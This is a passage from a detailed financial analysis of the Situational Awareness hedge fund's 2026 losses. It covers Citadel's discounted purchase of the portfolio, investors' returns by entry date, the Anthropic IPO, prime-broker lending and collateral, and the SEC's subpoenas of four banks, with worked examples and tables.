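Reuters could not find out how much Citadel made on the deal, but Wellington's returns allow a rough estimate. Wellington was up about 0.45% before the purchase and ended the month up 5.9%, so it gained about 5.4% in the last days of July. If all $71 billion that Citadel manages had gained the same percentage, the profit would be about $3.9 billion. The table subtracts the discount from that figure and shows how much share prices would have had to rise to account for the rest.

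| Market value of the shares bought | Discount | Value of the discount | Profit still to explain | Rise in the shares that would explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $16 billion | 10% | $1.6 billion | $2.3 billion | 14% |
| $16 billion | 15% | $2.4 billion | $1.5 billion | 9% |
| $12 billion | 10% | $1.2 billion | $2.7 billion | 22% |

In the first row, the discount accounts for about two fifths of the profit. The other three fifths must have come from the rebound or from Citadel's other trades. Only two trading days were left in July, so most of the five-day gains in CoreWeave and SK Hynix may have come too late to count. A 14% rise in two days is still believable for this portfolio, since Sandisk ended July about 25% above its Wednesday low.

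The $3.9 billion figure could be too high or too low. The tactical trading and equities funds gained more than Wellington over the month, but they may have earned some of that gain before the deal. If the published returns are after fees, the trading profit was larger. Citadel's many other teams also made and lost money on those two days.

### How a buyer hedges and sells such a portfolio

A firm can buy $16 billion of AI shares overnight without betting that AI shares will rise. It can short a fund that tracks chip companies, or a selection of similar shares, and then spend the following weeks selling what it bought.

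Let V be the market value of the shares and d the discount. The chip index moves by m, and the portfolio tends to move β times as much. Let e be any further change that is specific to these shares. If the buyer shorts h dollars of the index for each dollar of shares, its profit is

V × (d + e + (β − h)m)

Setting h equal to β removes the effect of the index. The buyer keeps the discount and still gains or loses from e, which is positive if the shares recover more than the index after the forced selling stops.

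The next table uses V = $16 billion, d = 10% and β = 2. In the good case, the index rises 5% and the shares gain a further 6% unrelated to the index. In the bad case, the index falls 5% and the shares lose a further 6%. All values except V and d are invented.

| Hedge | Profit in the good case | Profit in the bad case |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.2 billion | −$1.0 billion |
| $16 billion short | $3.4 billion | −$0.2 billion |
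| $32 billion short | $2.6 billion | $0.6 billion |

With a full hedge, the buyer makes money in both cases. But it has to short twice as much as it bought, and the hedge works only if β stays close to the estimate. SpotGamma found that the fund's holdings had fallen two to four times as much as the shares underlying its puts, so the right hedge size would have been hard to judge. Citadel has not published its hedges. Its other teams probably already had short positions that offset part of the purchase, and finding such overlaps is part of the job of a central risk team of the kind Ghose describes.

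Large sellers often use block trades, in which a bank or a few investors buy a large number of shares at a price agreed in advance, usually a little below the market. The seller accepts the discount to avoid pushing the price down with weeks of visible selling. For example, a 3% discount on $4 billion of blocks would cost $120 million, a small fraction of what Citadel gained by buying at 10% off.

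### Griffin's August letter

Griffin wrote to Citadel's investors on Friday 21 August, three weeks after the purchase. Hedgeweek's *Citadel offloads 80% of Situational Awareness portfolio*, which relays the Financial Times, reports that he told them Citadel had removed more than 80% of the "aggregate risk" it had taken over and had carried out almost 100 block trades, worth more than $4 billion in total. Some were among the market's largest block trades this year. Griffin wrote that the firm prided itself on being "front-footed and proactive during periods of market dislocation". Knab cites Business Insider, which also saw the letter, for the same figures.

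Hedgeweek's article also says that Citadel had sold more than 80% of the positions, and Knab's headline says 80% of the portfolio. Both claims go further than the letter's phrase, because a firm can reduce risk without selling shares. Suppose Citadel sold $10 billion of a $16 billion portfolio and hedged half the risk of the remaining $6 billion. It would have removed 81% of the risk while still owning 38% of the portfolio.

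If the block trades came to a little more than $4 billion, they made up roughly a quarter to a third of the purchase. In that case, Citadel must have used other methods for much of the rest, which could have included ordinary sales on the exchange, hedges and transfers to its own stock-picking teams.

Bawa (2026), in *Citadel Bought Situational Awareness's Book "With Conviction"*, reads the letter as proof that Citadel had planned from the first day to pass the risk on, and that investors were wrong to take the purchase as a sign of confidence in AI shares. Bawa is probably right about the plan, because a firm that wanted to own these companies for years would not have cut the risk by four fifths in three weeks. But on the night of 29 July, Citadel still had to judge that the shares would not fall by much more than the discount before it could sell or hedge them.

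Bawa also notes that the shares kept rising after Citadel sold, so it missed some of the recovery. The decision to sell looked less like a mistake by October, when AI shares fell sharply again.

According to the summary of Risk.net's November award article, *Hedge fund of the year*, Citadel "unwound the positions at a profit", which suggests that it had sold or hedged nearly everything by then.

### A rescue or a bargain?

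Reuters' first long account of the deal called Griffin one of Wall Street's "rescue buyers". Hedgeweek uses the term "crisis capital" instead, because Citadel buys assets on good terms and does not provide traditional bailouts.

The fund gave up about $1.6 billion through the discount and then missed the rebound, which supports the view that Citadel got a bargain. If the whole $16 billion portfolio rose 19% to 47% in five days, as the three shares with published gains did, the fund missed another $3 billion to $7.5 billion.

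But the fund could not have collected that money just by refusing to sell. Its lenders wanted repayment, and prices rose partly because Citadel had bought the fund's shares. The table compares four outcomes for the earlier example of $16 billion of shares with $12 billion of loans.

| What happens | What the shares bring in or are worth | Left after repaying $12 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The fund sells to Citadel at 10% off | $14.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
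| It sells bit by bit and prices end 20% lower | $14.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| It sells bit by bit and prices end 40% lower | $12.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| The lenders wait and prices rise 30% | $20.8 billion | $8.8 billion |

The last row shows what the fund missed, but that outcome required lenders who would wait through another possible crash. The lenders had little to gain by waiting, since they would get back at most $12 billion. The second and third rows are closer to the choice the fund actually had. A further 40% fall was plausible, since several of these shares had already lost that much in July.

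The number of bidders is evidence that 10% was a fair price for that night. If Citadel's offer had been much too low, Millennium or Jane Street could have offered more. The competition may have been weaker than it looks, though. Jane Street was having its worst month in years, and one of its partners, Turner Batty, later told staff that the losses had made the firm "more selective about risk". The strict limits Ghose described also suggest that Millennium would have struggled to take so many similar shares at once.

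A 10% discount also gave Citadel little protection. It would not have covered a one-day fall like SK Hynix's on 28 July, and the Korean market had crashed again on the morning before the deal. Citadel took a serious risk and was well paid for it. The sale was probably better for the fund than another week of forced selling, so it was both a rescue for the fund and a bargain for Citadel. Other holders of the same shares also benefited, without having to give up a discount.

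With hindsight, selling the Anthropic shares might have cost the fund less. If the $3.5 billion on offer was their value before the 20% discount, the fund would have given up $700 million and raised $2.8 billion. At 4x leverage, that would have let it keep about $11 billion of the listed shares, and a 30% rebound would have earned it more than $3 billion. But the fund would still have been in debt and exposed to the market on Thursday morning, with no large buyer for its listed shares. Anthropic also had to approve the transfer, and its shares were the fund's only large asset that lenders could not force it to sell.

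## What was left for the fund and its investors

The fund still had about $10 billion after the sale, roughly half of it in Anthropic. 张 reports that Aschenbrenner told investors in his letter of 30 July that he had removed all leverage from the portfolio. Without loans, the fund no longer had to sell when prices fell.

The fund first bought Anthropic shares in early 2025, and the investment has since risen about 14.8-fold, according to 凤凰网's *AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026), a Chinese report on Aschenbrenner's November letter. If the fund bought the whole stake then, it paid between $300 million and $500 million, and about $4.5 billion of the $10 billion was profit on that single private purchase. The fund kept the stake intact through July partly because it was so hard to sell.

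### Returns by date of investment

The fund gained 439% in the first half of 2026, so $100 invested on 1 January was worth $539 on 30 June. It then lost 65% after fees in the third quarter, Hedgeweek reports, citing the Wall Street Journal's account of the November letter. That left about $189, a gain of 89%, which matches the 88.5% that Aschenbrenner gave for the year through September.

The fund lost 65% over the quarter, slightly less than the 67% it lost in July, so it made money over August and September. Dividing 0.35 by 0.33 gives a gain of about 6% for the two months, or between 3% and 9% allowing for rounding.

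Someone who invested $100 on 1 July had $35 left at the end of September and needed a gain of 186% to get back to $100. Earlier investors were much better off. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a blog post (Varun, 2026), lists returns of 67%, 33% and 56% for the last three quarters of 2025. It gives no source, but the numbers are plausible. Compounding the last two with the fund's reported gains of 47% for the first half of 2025 and 270% for January to May 2026 gives a total gain of about 1,030%, close to the 1,000% that the Journal reported.

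| Date of investment | Value of $100 on 30 June 2026 | Value on 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2025 | $1,868 | $654 |
| 1 July 2025 | $1,118 | $391 |
| 1 October 2025 | $841 | $294 |
| 1 January 2026 | $539 | $189 |
| 1 June 2026 | $146 | $51 |
| 1 July 2026 | $100 | $35 |

Anyone who invested after the fund's gain for the year had passed 88.5% was losing money at the end of September. The fund passed that level sometime between January and the end of May 2026.

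### How investors can lose money in a fund that is up 88.5%

A fund's percentage return measures the gain or loss on money that stayed in the fund for the whole period, regardless of how much was invested at each point. Suppose one investor puts in $100 on 1 January and another puts in $500 on 1 July. At the end of September, their stakes are worth $189 and $175 respectively. Together they have lost $236 of their $600, although the fund reports a gain of 88.5% for the year.

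More generally, let E be the money in the fund on 1 January and N the money that investors added on 1 July. By the end of September, the January money had gained 0.885E and the July money had lost 0.65N. Investors as a group lost money if

N > (0.885 / 0.65) × E = 1.36E

By 1 July the January money had grown to 5.39E, so new money equal to a quarter of that would have been enough. If the fund had about $30 billion of capital at the start of July, as estimated earlier, the threshold was about $6 billion of new money.

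Private funds report to the SEC, on a notice called Form D, how much they have raised. kiankyars found that the main US fund had raised $998 million from 65 investors by September 2025 and $1.76 billion from 93 investors by 10 March 2026. A smaller offshore fund raised money separately.

Even if the $998 million had earned every gain since April 2025, and the remaining $764 million every gain since October, the total would have reached only about $25 billion by the end of June. The other $5 billion would have to be money invested later and the profits on it. The true amount of later money and profits was probably larger, because many of the earlier investors must have arrived after the dates assumed here. But money that arrived in April also shared in the spring's gains, which raises the threshold. Investors as a group quite possibly lost money in 2026, but confirming it would require the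 fund's monthly records.

Investors are less likely to have lost money over the fund's whole life. They had put in roughly $2 billion by March, and about $10 billion remained after the sale. To have lost money overall, they would have had to add more than $8 billion between mid-March and July, about four times as much as in the fund's first 16 months.

Most of the July loss fell on outsiders. Aschenbrenner's firm and people connected to it owned about 4% of the fund, according to the regulatory disclosure from the end of March. If their share was similar in July and the fund lost about $20 billion, they lost about $800 million.

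### Fees and withdrawals

The fund has not made its fees public, but they affect the returns in the table. If the manager takes 20% of each year's profits in December, then on 30 June the fund would have set aside about $110 for the manager on top of the January investor's $539. By the end of September the profit was much smaller, so the fee would have fallen to about $22, offsetting part of the January investor's loss. Someone who invested on 1 July had no earlier profits, so no fee reduction would offset their loss, and they would have about $32 left instead of $35.

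Many hedge funds also use a high-water mark, so an investor pays the manager no share of profits until the investment passes its previous peak. Under that rule, the manager would earn nothing from the July investor's profits until the fund had gained 186%. Managers in this position sometimes close a fund and open another, where they can earn performance fees from the first dollar of profit, but Aschenbrenner has kept this one open.

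The fund's withdrawal rules are also not public. Hedge funds usually let investors take money out only on certain dates and after giving notice, and some limit how much can leave at once. These rules matter more when a fund holds mostly private shares, because many withdrawals at once could force it to sell shares at a discount even if it had no debt. There is no sign of that so far. The fund had about $10 billion at the end of July and still had more than $10 billion in mid-November, according to the Financial Times report that Hedgeweek relayed.

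### The return to public markets

On 6 August, a week after the sale, Stanciuc reported a new $400 million investment by the fund. Hedgeweek, citing CNBC, says the fund resumed trading in public markets in September. The two reports can both be right if the fund made that investment directly with a company, not on an exchange.

The company may have been SharonAI, an Australian business that rents out computing power for AI. It was the largest holding in the fund's 13F filing for the end of September, at more than $440 million. The filing also showed about $39 million of CleanSpark, $21 million of IREN, $20 million of the Bitcoin miner Bitdeer, and $11 million of Fermi. The fund may have owned some of these shares all along, because it had kept the publicly traded holdings that it had not financed with loans.

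These five positions come to about $530 million. The whole filing was worth about $1.6 billion, based on the 92% drop from June that Beren reported. Much of the rest was probably in the fund's call options on Nebius, Sandisk, Bloom Energy and a fund of memory-chip companies. Since 13Fs overstate the money invested in options, the fund had less than $1.6 billion invested.

Call options can multiply gains and losses without a loan. If a call on a $100 share costs $10, an investor with $100 can buy ten of them and profit from a rise in $1,000 of shares. The investor can lose the whole $100 but no more, and no bank can demand extra collateral. Aschenbrenner could therefore truthfully tell investors that the fund had stopped borrowing while it was still making some highly leveraged bets.

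AI shares fell sharply again in October. SharonAI lost 58% that month, IREN lost 41% and Nebius lost 35%. SharonAI lost another 11% in November. A 13F filing shows holdings on a single day, so it is unclear whether the fund still held these positions when prices fell.

The filing still allows a rough limit on the fund's losses. If the fund kept all of its SharonAI shares, it lost about $255 million on them in October, or 2.4% of a portfolio of about $10.6 billion. Even if everything in the filing had become worthless, the loss would have been about 15%. That is far less than the fund lost in July, but the estimate excludes anything it bought after September and holdings that a 13F omits.

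### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic listed in November, as Aschenbrenner had said in July that it might. Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that it had priced 980 million shares at $83 each and that trading would begin on Nasdaq the next day under the symbol ANT. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) gives the same valuation, citing Axios, and compares it with the $965 billion valuation in a private funding round in May. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*, says the share sale was larger than SpaceX's.

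Existing shareholders gained less than the rise in Anthropic's valuation, because the $1.5 trillion includes about $79 billion raised by selling new shares. Without that money, the valuation was about $1.42 trillion, 47% more than in May. If the $5 billion estimate of the fund's stake was based on the May price, the stake was worth about $7.4 billion at $83 a share.

The share price then moved a great deal within a week. The table uses the prices in BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026) and assumes that the fund sold nothing.

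| | Price of an Anthropic share | Estimated value of the fund's stake |
|---|---|---|
| Offering price, 18 November | $83.00 | $7.4 billion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $9.9 billion |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | $8.7 billion |
| Low on 25 November | $73.85 | $6.6 billion |

The fund cannot have sold much of the stake in the offering. Anthropic's announcement does not name the existing shareholders who sold, but together they sold less than $2 billion of shares. Companies usually bar existing shareholders from selling for some months after a listing, so the fund may not have been able to sell at the high first-day prices.

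On the night of 29 July, the fund had been willing to sell $3.5 billion of these shares at a 20% discount. If that amount was also based on the May price, the buyers would have paid $2.8 billion for shares worth about $5.2 billion at the offering price. At $83 a share, the stake had gained $2.4 billion since then, more than the discount of about $1.6 billion that Citadel received. At the low of 25 November, the gain and the discount were about equal.

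The listing recovered only a small part of recent investors' losses. A gain of $2.4 billion on a $10.6 billion portfolio is about 23%, which would raise the July investor's $35 to $43, before any losses in October.

The listing also changed the portfolio's split between public and private companies. Aschenbrenner told investors in a November letter that it was about 70% public and 30% private. The published accounts of the letter don't say which group includes Anthropic, but it must be the public one. With the stake at $7.4 billion, the whole fund would be worth about $13 billion. Anthropic and the $1.6 billion of positions in the September filing make up 69% of that. The September positions alone make up only 12%, so if Anthropic counted as private, the fund would have had to buy about $7.5 billion of other listed shares in under two months to reach 70%. BigGo Finance adds that the split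 was the opposite in August, which is consistent with a very large holding moving from private to public.

By this estimate, more than half of the fund was in one company, so it had not gone back to a broad portfolio of listed shares.

### The November letter

Aschenbrenner sent investors the fund's third-quarter results in a 167-page letter dated 24 November. A stock analyst later posted it online, according to a Business Insider report cited by Dina. Much of the letter is about the future of AI, and Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, will arrive in 2028.

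He also wrote that the firm had learned how badly it could misjudge things and "how merciless the market is" when it does, BigGo Finance reports. Varun quotes him as saying that the firm had "an arrogant West Coast attitude" toward East Coast investors and thought it could ignore their views on AI.

In his November letter, Aschenbrenner was as enthusiastic about prices as he had been before the sale. He described the opportunities as "the highest potential return we have seen in the lifetime of the fund". In his letter of 24 July, six days before the sale, he had called AI shares the most attractive since early 2025. In both letters, the published results stop at the end of the previous quarter and leave out a sharp fall in AI shares that had already happened. Aschenbrenner was asking investors for money in July, but the fund was not accepting any in November.

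凤凰网 reports that the fund's main investments are now Anthropic, memory chips and spot computing power. Spot computing power is capacity that customers rent at the current market price instead of under a long contract. Aschenbrenner wrote that the fund might reduce its Anthropic holding as it would any other, but that "even from a blank slate" he would make it the largest position.

Dina's article reports that he expects Nvidia to lose value and that the fund has suspended short selling. Only the headline says he is betting against Nvidia. The fund could still bet against Nvidia with puts, as it did in March.

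### A larger staff and plans to borrow again

The fund had eight employees, according to a regulatory filing in June, when it managed tens of billions of dollars. By mid-November it had about 30, Hedgeweek reports. Aschenbrenner's letter lists 20 people who joined this year, including Kimberly Summe, the chief compliance officer.

The fund was still looking for a chief risk officer in late November. A chief risk officer measures how much a fund could lose and, at a well-run firm, stops the manager from taking positions that are too large. The appointment will change little unless the new officer can overrule Aschenbrenner, who owned between 50% and 75% of the management firm in March, according to kiankyars. Carl Shulman, the director of research, owned between 25% and 50%.

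Five days before the date of the letter, the Financial Times reported that Aschenbrenner had been discussing a relaunch, "Situational Awareness 2.0", with investors and prime brokers. He was considering raising new money in 2027 and borrowing from banks again, but had not made a final decision on either. In the letter, he wrote that the fund was closed to new money for now, that he expected to short shares again one day, and that he might borrow again, though less than before.

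In the same letter, he summed up the fund's new attitude to risk as "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never." This is a strict standard, because if he is totally wrong about AI, the shares he favors could fall much further than they did in July. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, lost 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, after the dot-com boom.

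The fund could borrow only a little if it had to survive such a fall, according to the earlier margin call formula. The table gives the drop in prices that would trigger a margin call at modest leverage, for lenders who require capital equal to 15% or 30% of the positions' value.

| Leverage | Fall that brings a margin call at 15% | Fall that brings a margin call at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25x | 76% | 71% |
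| 1.5x | 61% | 52% |
| 2x | 41% | 29% |

Even at 1.25x leverage, a fall like the one after the dot-com boom would trigger a margin call. At 2x, a repeat of July could trigger one if lenders raised their requirement to 30%. Short selling adds to the risk because brokers also demand collateral for short positions. Taken literally, Aschenbrenner's promise therefore rules out almost all ordinary bank borrowing against a portfolio of AI shares. He could keep it by using options or loans that the lender cannot call in early, but both are usually more expensive.

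The Anthropic listing makes it easier for the fund to borrow, because banks are much more willing to lend against listed shares than private ones. It also makes borrowing more dangerous. If the fund pledges its Anthropic shares for a new loan, lenders could force it to sell them, which they could not do in July.

The promise to avoid "existential risk" protects the firm more than it protects investors, because a fund without debt can lose 90% of its value and continue to exist. Situational Awareness survived, but investors who joined on 1 July have already lost about two thirds of their money.

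## Why the banks lent, and what regulators have asked

The fund's lenders fared much better in July than its newest investors. No bank has reported a loss on its loans to the fund, and a loss is very unlikely, because the fund repaid its debts and still had about $10 billion. But the banks had lent tens of billions of dollars, much of it against a few volatile shares. Only four of the fund's eight employees were investment professionals, according to a Financial Times count cited in The Next Web's *The SEC has subpoenaed four banks over Situational Awareness*.

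Sosnick names Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan as prime brokers that agreed to the sale. Regulatory filings also list Citigroup, according to 金融界's *美监管机构传唤华尔街大行 调查暴亏的AI对冲基金Situational Awareness* (2026), a Chinese report on the SEC's inquiry.

### How a prime broker earns money

A prime broker lends to a fund at a higher interest rate than it pays to borrow the money. It also earns commissions on the fund's trades and fees for lending it shares to short. A fund with $1 billion of capital and 4x leverage owes $3 billion, so if the difference in interest rates is half a percentage point, the broker earns $15 million a year from the loan. If the fund's capital grows to $10 billion at the same leverage, the broker earns $150 million.

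Rising share prices help the bank too, because they increase the value of the collateral and let the client borrow more. Money from new investors does the same. Sosnick writes, without giving a source, that as much as $20 billion of the fund's growth came from new money. He also writes that its brokers were "undoubtedly quite willing" to help it grow.

The bank does not share in the fund's profits, but it can lose part of its loan. Ignoring other fees, lending is profitable on average only if the yearly chance that the fund fails is below the interest margin divided by the share of the loan the bank would then lose. With a margin of 0.5% and a loss of 10%, that limit is 5%, or one year in 20. Credit Suisse earned less than $20 million in fees from Archegos in 2020 and lost $5.5 billion on it the next year.

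Financing revenue at BNP Paribas, Barclays, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley rose 25% in 2025 to more than $24 billion, about 30% of their markets revenue, according to AllMind's *Hedge Fund Leverage Powered by a Few Key Banks Sparks Concerns*, a summary of an S&P Global report. A bank that turned away a fast-growing hedge fund could expect a competitor to finance it.

### How banks set collateral requirements

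A Federal Reserve rule, Regulation T, normally limits a broker's loan to half the price of the shares. Large funds can use other arrangements, in which the amount a fund must put up depends on estimated losses. Under the US version, called portfolio margin, the usual test for a single stock is a 15% price move, which would allow leverage of up to 6.7x. Banks can ask for more than this minimum, and usually do for large or volatile holdings.

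A bank needs enough collateral to cover the fall in prices while it sells a failed client's shares. A simple formula for the requirement is

m = zσ√n

σ is the daily volatility, n is the number of days the sale takes, and z reflects how cautious the bank wants to be. A z of 2.33 covers 99% of cases if price changes follow a normal distribution. With that z, a σ of 4% and a five-day sale, m is about 21%, which allows leverage of 4.8x.

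Real prices have more extreme days than a normal distribution predicts. Under that distribution, a stock with a daily volatility of 4% would fall 14.65% in one day, as SK Hynix did on 28 July, about once in 30 years.

How a bank treats short positions can matter even more. The invented fund from earlier has $100 of capital, owns $200 of AI infrastructure shares and is short $100 of software shares. A bank that subtracts the short positions and asks for 15% of the rest requires $15. A bank that adds the two sides together and asks for 15% of the total requires $45. If the bank wants enough to cover a collapse of confidence in AI in which both sides move 30% against the fund, it requires $90.

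The Financial Times reported, according to Hedgeweek, that Jefferies, a smaller Wall Street bank, declined to act as the fund's prime broker because of concerns about the fund's hedging. The bank's detailed reasons are not public, but the July losses justified the concern. The other lenders either missed the problem with the hedges or accepted it.

### Why each bank may see only part of the risk

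Hedge funds often use several prime brokers, partly to get better terms and partly so that one bank's problems can't stop them from trading. Client confidentiality usually prevents each bank from asking the others what they have lent the same fund.

This can make the collateral requirement much too low. Suppose four banks each finance a quarter of the same holding, and each could sell its quarter in five days if nobody else were selling. If the client fails, all four sell at once and the sale takes 20 days. Because the formula uses the square root of n, the correct requirement is twice what each bank calculated.

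| | Days to sell | Collateral required | Highest leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bank considers only its own share | 5 | 21% | 4.8x |
| Each bank allows for the other three | 20 | 42% | 2.4x |

The formula treats the bank as if it held all the shares until the last day. Selling steadily would lower both requirements, but the second would still be twice the first.

Banks can ask a client for its total borrowing and largest positions. In December 2021, the Federal Reserve told them to get this information and to consider tougher terms for clients that withheld it. Clients may give false answers, as Archegos did. A jury convicted its founder of fraud in 2024. Nobody has accused Situational Awareness of misleading its lenders. bitfinance reported that the portfolio was split among four brokers, but did not report what each broker knew about the others.

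Public filings were too old to help much. In July the latest 13F filing showed the fund's holdings at the end of March. By the end of June its Sandisk shares were worth nearly eight times as much, but the filing that showed this did not come out until mid-August.

### What the fund had to disclose

Besides 13Fs, the fund's management company files two main forms. Form ADV publicly describes an investment firm and its funds. Form PF, which Congress required after the 2008 financial crisis, gives regulators confidential information about a private fund's borrowing and risks.

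| Disclosure | Who sees it, and when | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13F | The public, up to 45 days after the quarter | US-listed shares and some options | Debt, short sales, most swaps and shares listed only abroad |
| Form ADV | The public, at least once a year | Gross assets, number of investors, names of prime brokers | Individual holdings and the fund's debt |
| Schedule 13D | The public, within five business days | Stakes above 5% of a company | Smaller stakes |
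| Quarterly Form PF | Regulators, up to 60 days after the quarter | Borrowing, main lenders and types of investment | Changes since the quarter ended |
| Urgent Form PF report | The SEC, within 72 hours | Severe losses, large margin increases, missed margin calls and the loss of a prime broker | Most of the portfolio |

An outsider could therefore learn the names of the banks but not how much they had lent. Form ADV lists gross assets, which include whatever a fund bought with loans, so readers cannot calculate leverage from it. This is one reason reports of the fund's size conflict. According to The Next Web, The New York Times puts the fund's peak at more than $30 billion, plus tens of billions in borrowed money. The $30 billion figure is close to the capital estimated earlier.

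The SEC could see more, but its quarterly information was also out of date. The Form PF for the quarter ending in June was not due until the end of August, a month after the sale.

A large hedge fund must file an urgent report with the SEC if it loses 20% of its value, roughly its capital, over a period of ten business days. At leverage of 2x, a 10% fall in its positions is enough. The chip index was down 18.2% for July by the 17th, so the fund had probably passed that threshold by then. If so, the SEC should have had a confidential report by about 20 July, several days before Aschenbrenner invited his investors to add money. But the SEC does not set leverage limits for hedge funds, and the report would not have let it order the fund to borrow less.

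### Rules proposed after Archegos

Archegos managed one family's money, so it did not have to file Form ADV or Form PF. Its swaps did not appear in public filings either. Regulators and lawmakers proposed several changes in the following years, not all of them because of Archegos.

| Proposal | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Public reports of large swap positions | The SEC proposed it in December 2021 and withdrew it in June 2025 |
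| Urgent Form PF reports | The SEC adopted them in May 2023, and they took effect that December |
| More detail in quarterly Form PF filings | Regulators adopted it in February 2024 but later postponed it to October 2026 |
| Monthly reports of large short positions | The SEC adopted them in October 2023 but later postponed them to January 2028 |
| Counting some cash-settled derivatives toward the 5% threshold for Schedule 13D | The SEC dropped the rule in October 2023 and issued guidance instead |
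| Registration of large family offices | A House committee approved a bill in 2021, but Congress did not pass it |

The swap rule would have been the biggest change for the public. An investor whose swaps on one company's shares passed $300 million would have had to disclose them by the next business day. The rule would have applied to Situational Awareness only if the fund used large swaps, and there is no direct evidence that it did.

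The rule might also have made a crisis like July's worse. Opponents argued that fast public reports would help rivals trade against investors in trouble. This fund's holdings were already easy to guess from its 13Fs, and some traders probably sold ahead of it. Next-day reports would have given those traders better information, so there is a good case for telling lenders and regulators more than the public.

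The SEC has had more information about swaps since November 2021, when dealers began reporting individual swaps on shares to databases that it can search. The published versions omit the parties' names. The SEC would publish the short-position reports only as totals for each company's stock, so even if those reports had been required, outsiders could not have learned from them how much Adobe stock this fund had shorted.

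### The SEC's subpoenas

The New York Times reported on 24 August that the SEC had subpoenaed Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America. The SEC asked when the fund had made its trades and what it had told its lenders about its borrowing, according to The Next Web, and ordered the banks to preserve any information they had about the fund. All four banks declined to comment.

According to Parmar and colleagues, the fund said it expected regulators to examine funds with high profiles, large returns or dramatic losses, and promised to "cooperate to the fullest extent with any regulatory request". The SEC has not accused the fund of wrongdoing. A source cited by 金融界 said in August that the inquiry was still at the information-gathering stage.

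SEC staff can issue subpoenas only under a formal order of investigation, which the commissioners themselves have had to approve since March 2025. The inquiry is therefore more serious than an informal request for records, although formal investigations often end without charges.

The SEC has not said what it is looking for. The documents could show whether the fund was already facing margin calls when it asked investors for money on 24 July, and whether anyone who knew about the fund's difficulties traded on that knowledge. Citadel declined to say whether it had received a subpoena.

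By early December there were no reports of charges by the SEC, or of a new rule or congressional hearing prompted by the fund's losses.

### Questions from central banks

The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England have asked global banks about their exposure to large trading firms, including Jane Street and Citadel Securities. Jane Street's $15 billion loss in July prompted the questions, according to Hedgeweek's *Fed and BoE tighten scrutiny of banks’ trading-firm exposures*, which relays a September report by the Financial Times. Situational Awareness is not the main focus of the inquiry, though part of Jane Street's loss came from its investment in the fund.

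The two central banks are especially interested in how exposures change during the day. A bank that checks a client's collateral only after the market closes may discover a shortfall too late, because prices can move sharply in a few hours. After Archegos, JPMorgan warned clients to expect demands for cash up to seven times a day, according to the Risk.net article *JP Morgan warns hedge funds to expect intraday margin calls*.

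The Bank of England had also been examining London prime brokers' rapidly growing loans against Asian shares. Such lending is closer to this fund's situation, given its large order for SK Hynix shares, but it is not publicly known whether the fund borrowed in London.

The European Central Bank has taken no reported action over the fund. It contacted BNP Paribas and Société Générale in November after hedge funds lost money in October, according to Hedgeweek's *ECB contacts BNP Paribas and SocGen over hedge fund exposures*.

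### Did the safeguards work?

The outcome for the lenders suggests that they did. The banks demanded collateral, the fund sold shares and the loans were safe. Banks had lost about $10 billion in total on Archegos.

The lenders also had protection beyond the listed shares, because prime brokers can usually claim a client's other assets if the collateral falls short. In the earlier example of $16 billion of shares and $12 billion of loans, two more days like SK Hynix's on 28 July would have used up the fund's own money in those shares. But the fund ended July with about $10 billion, of which $2.4 billion would have come from the sale in this example, so its other assets were worth about $7.6 billion. If the lenders could claim those assets, the shares could have lost more than 70% of their value before the lenders lost money.

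That second layer of protection was partly luck, because it depended on Anthropic's valuation holding up. The banks also could not have sold Anthropic shares quickly, so a bank that needed cash that week would have sold listed shares first.

Pirrong asks why the prime brokers "supply so much leverage to back a poorly diversified strategy", and argues that Citadel prevented the kind of fire sale that followed Archegos. In this reading, the loans were safe because one firm could pay about $14 billion overnight.

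Both readings are partly right, but they concern different risks. Margin calls protected each bank by making the fund sell, and those sales lowered prices for everyone else who owned the same shares. Preventing a wider fire sale required a buyer, and no rule guarantees there will be one. The few firms large enough to bid often own similar shares themselves, as Jane Street did.

The sale also moved the shares to another client of the same banks. Griffin thanked the prime brokerage teams "at the banks serving both firms", according to AskFuzz's *citadel sheds 4b from situational awareness portfolio*. If Citadel borrowed from those banks to pay for the shares, the banks replaced a weak borrower with a much stronger one but still had loans backed by shares in AI companies.

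After Archegos, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that regulators "need to rely on more than luck", as quoted in ABC 17 News' *Hedge fund meltdown*. A near miss can make it harder for regulators to do so, because lenders that were fully repaid may conclude that their terms were strict enough.

Since July, JPMorgan has told the fund that it would end their lending relationship, according to a source in the Reuters report *JPMorgan curbed lending to Situational Awareness after AI losses, source says*, carried by KSL. The fund had already stopped borrowing, so this limited only its future credit. Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Bank of America remained its brokers, and it began working with a smaller firm, Clear Street. By November, it was discussing loans with Jefferies, which had once turned it down.

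Banks have also become more exposed to share prices through the collateral they accept. In September, Buttle (2026) reported in *Major US banks' equity collateral surges to record $140bn* that the shares clients had pledged to major US banks against derivatives had reached a record $140 billion. These shares overtook US government bonds as the fourth-largest type of such collateral. When stock markets crash, this collateral loses value just when clients who bet on rising shares are least able to add more.

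## What the losses show about the AI forecasts

Some commentators treated the July loss as a verdict on Aschenbrenner's view of AI. His fund, though, depended on four separate claims:

- AI systems will keep improving fast.
- Companies will keep spending more on computing.
- The shares of the companies that supply this computing are too cheap.
- A fund can hold those shares with borrowed money through any fall.

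Each claim can be false even if all the claims above it are true. The claim about borrowing proved false in July. The month's prices are weak evidence on whether the shares were too cheap, and almost no evidence about AI itself. For example, Alphabet raised its spending forecast a week before the sale to Citadel, and its shares fell anyway.

### The essay's predictions in late 2026

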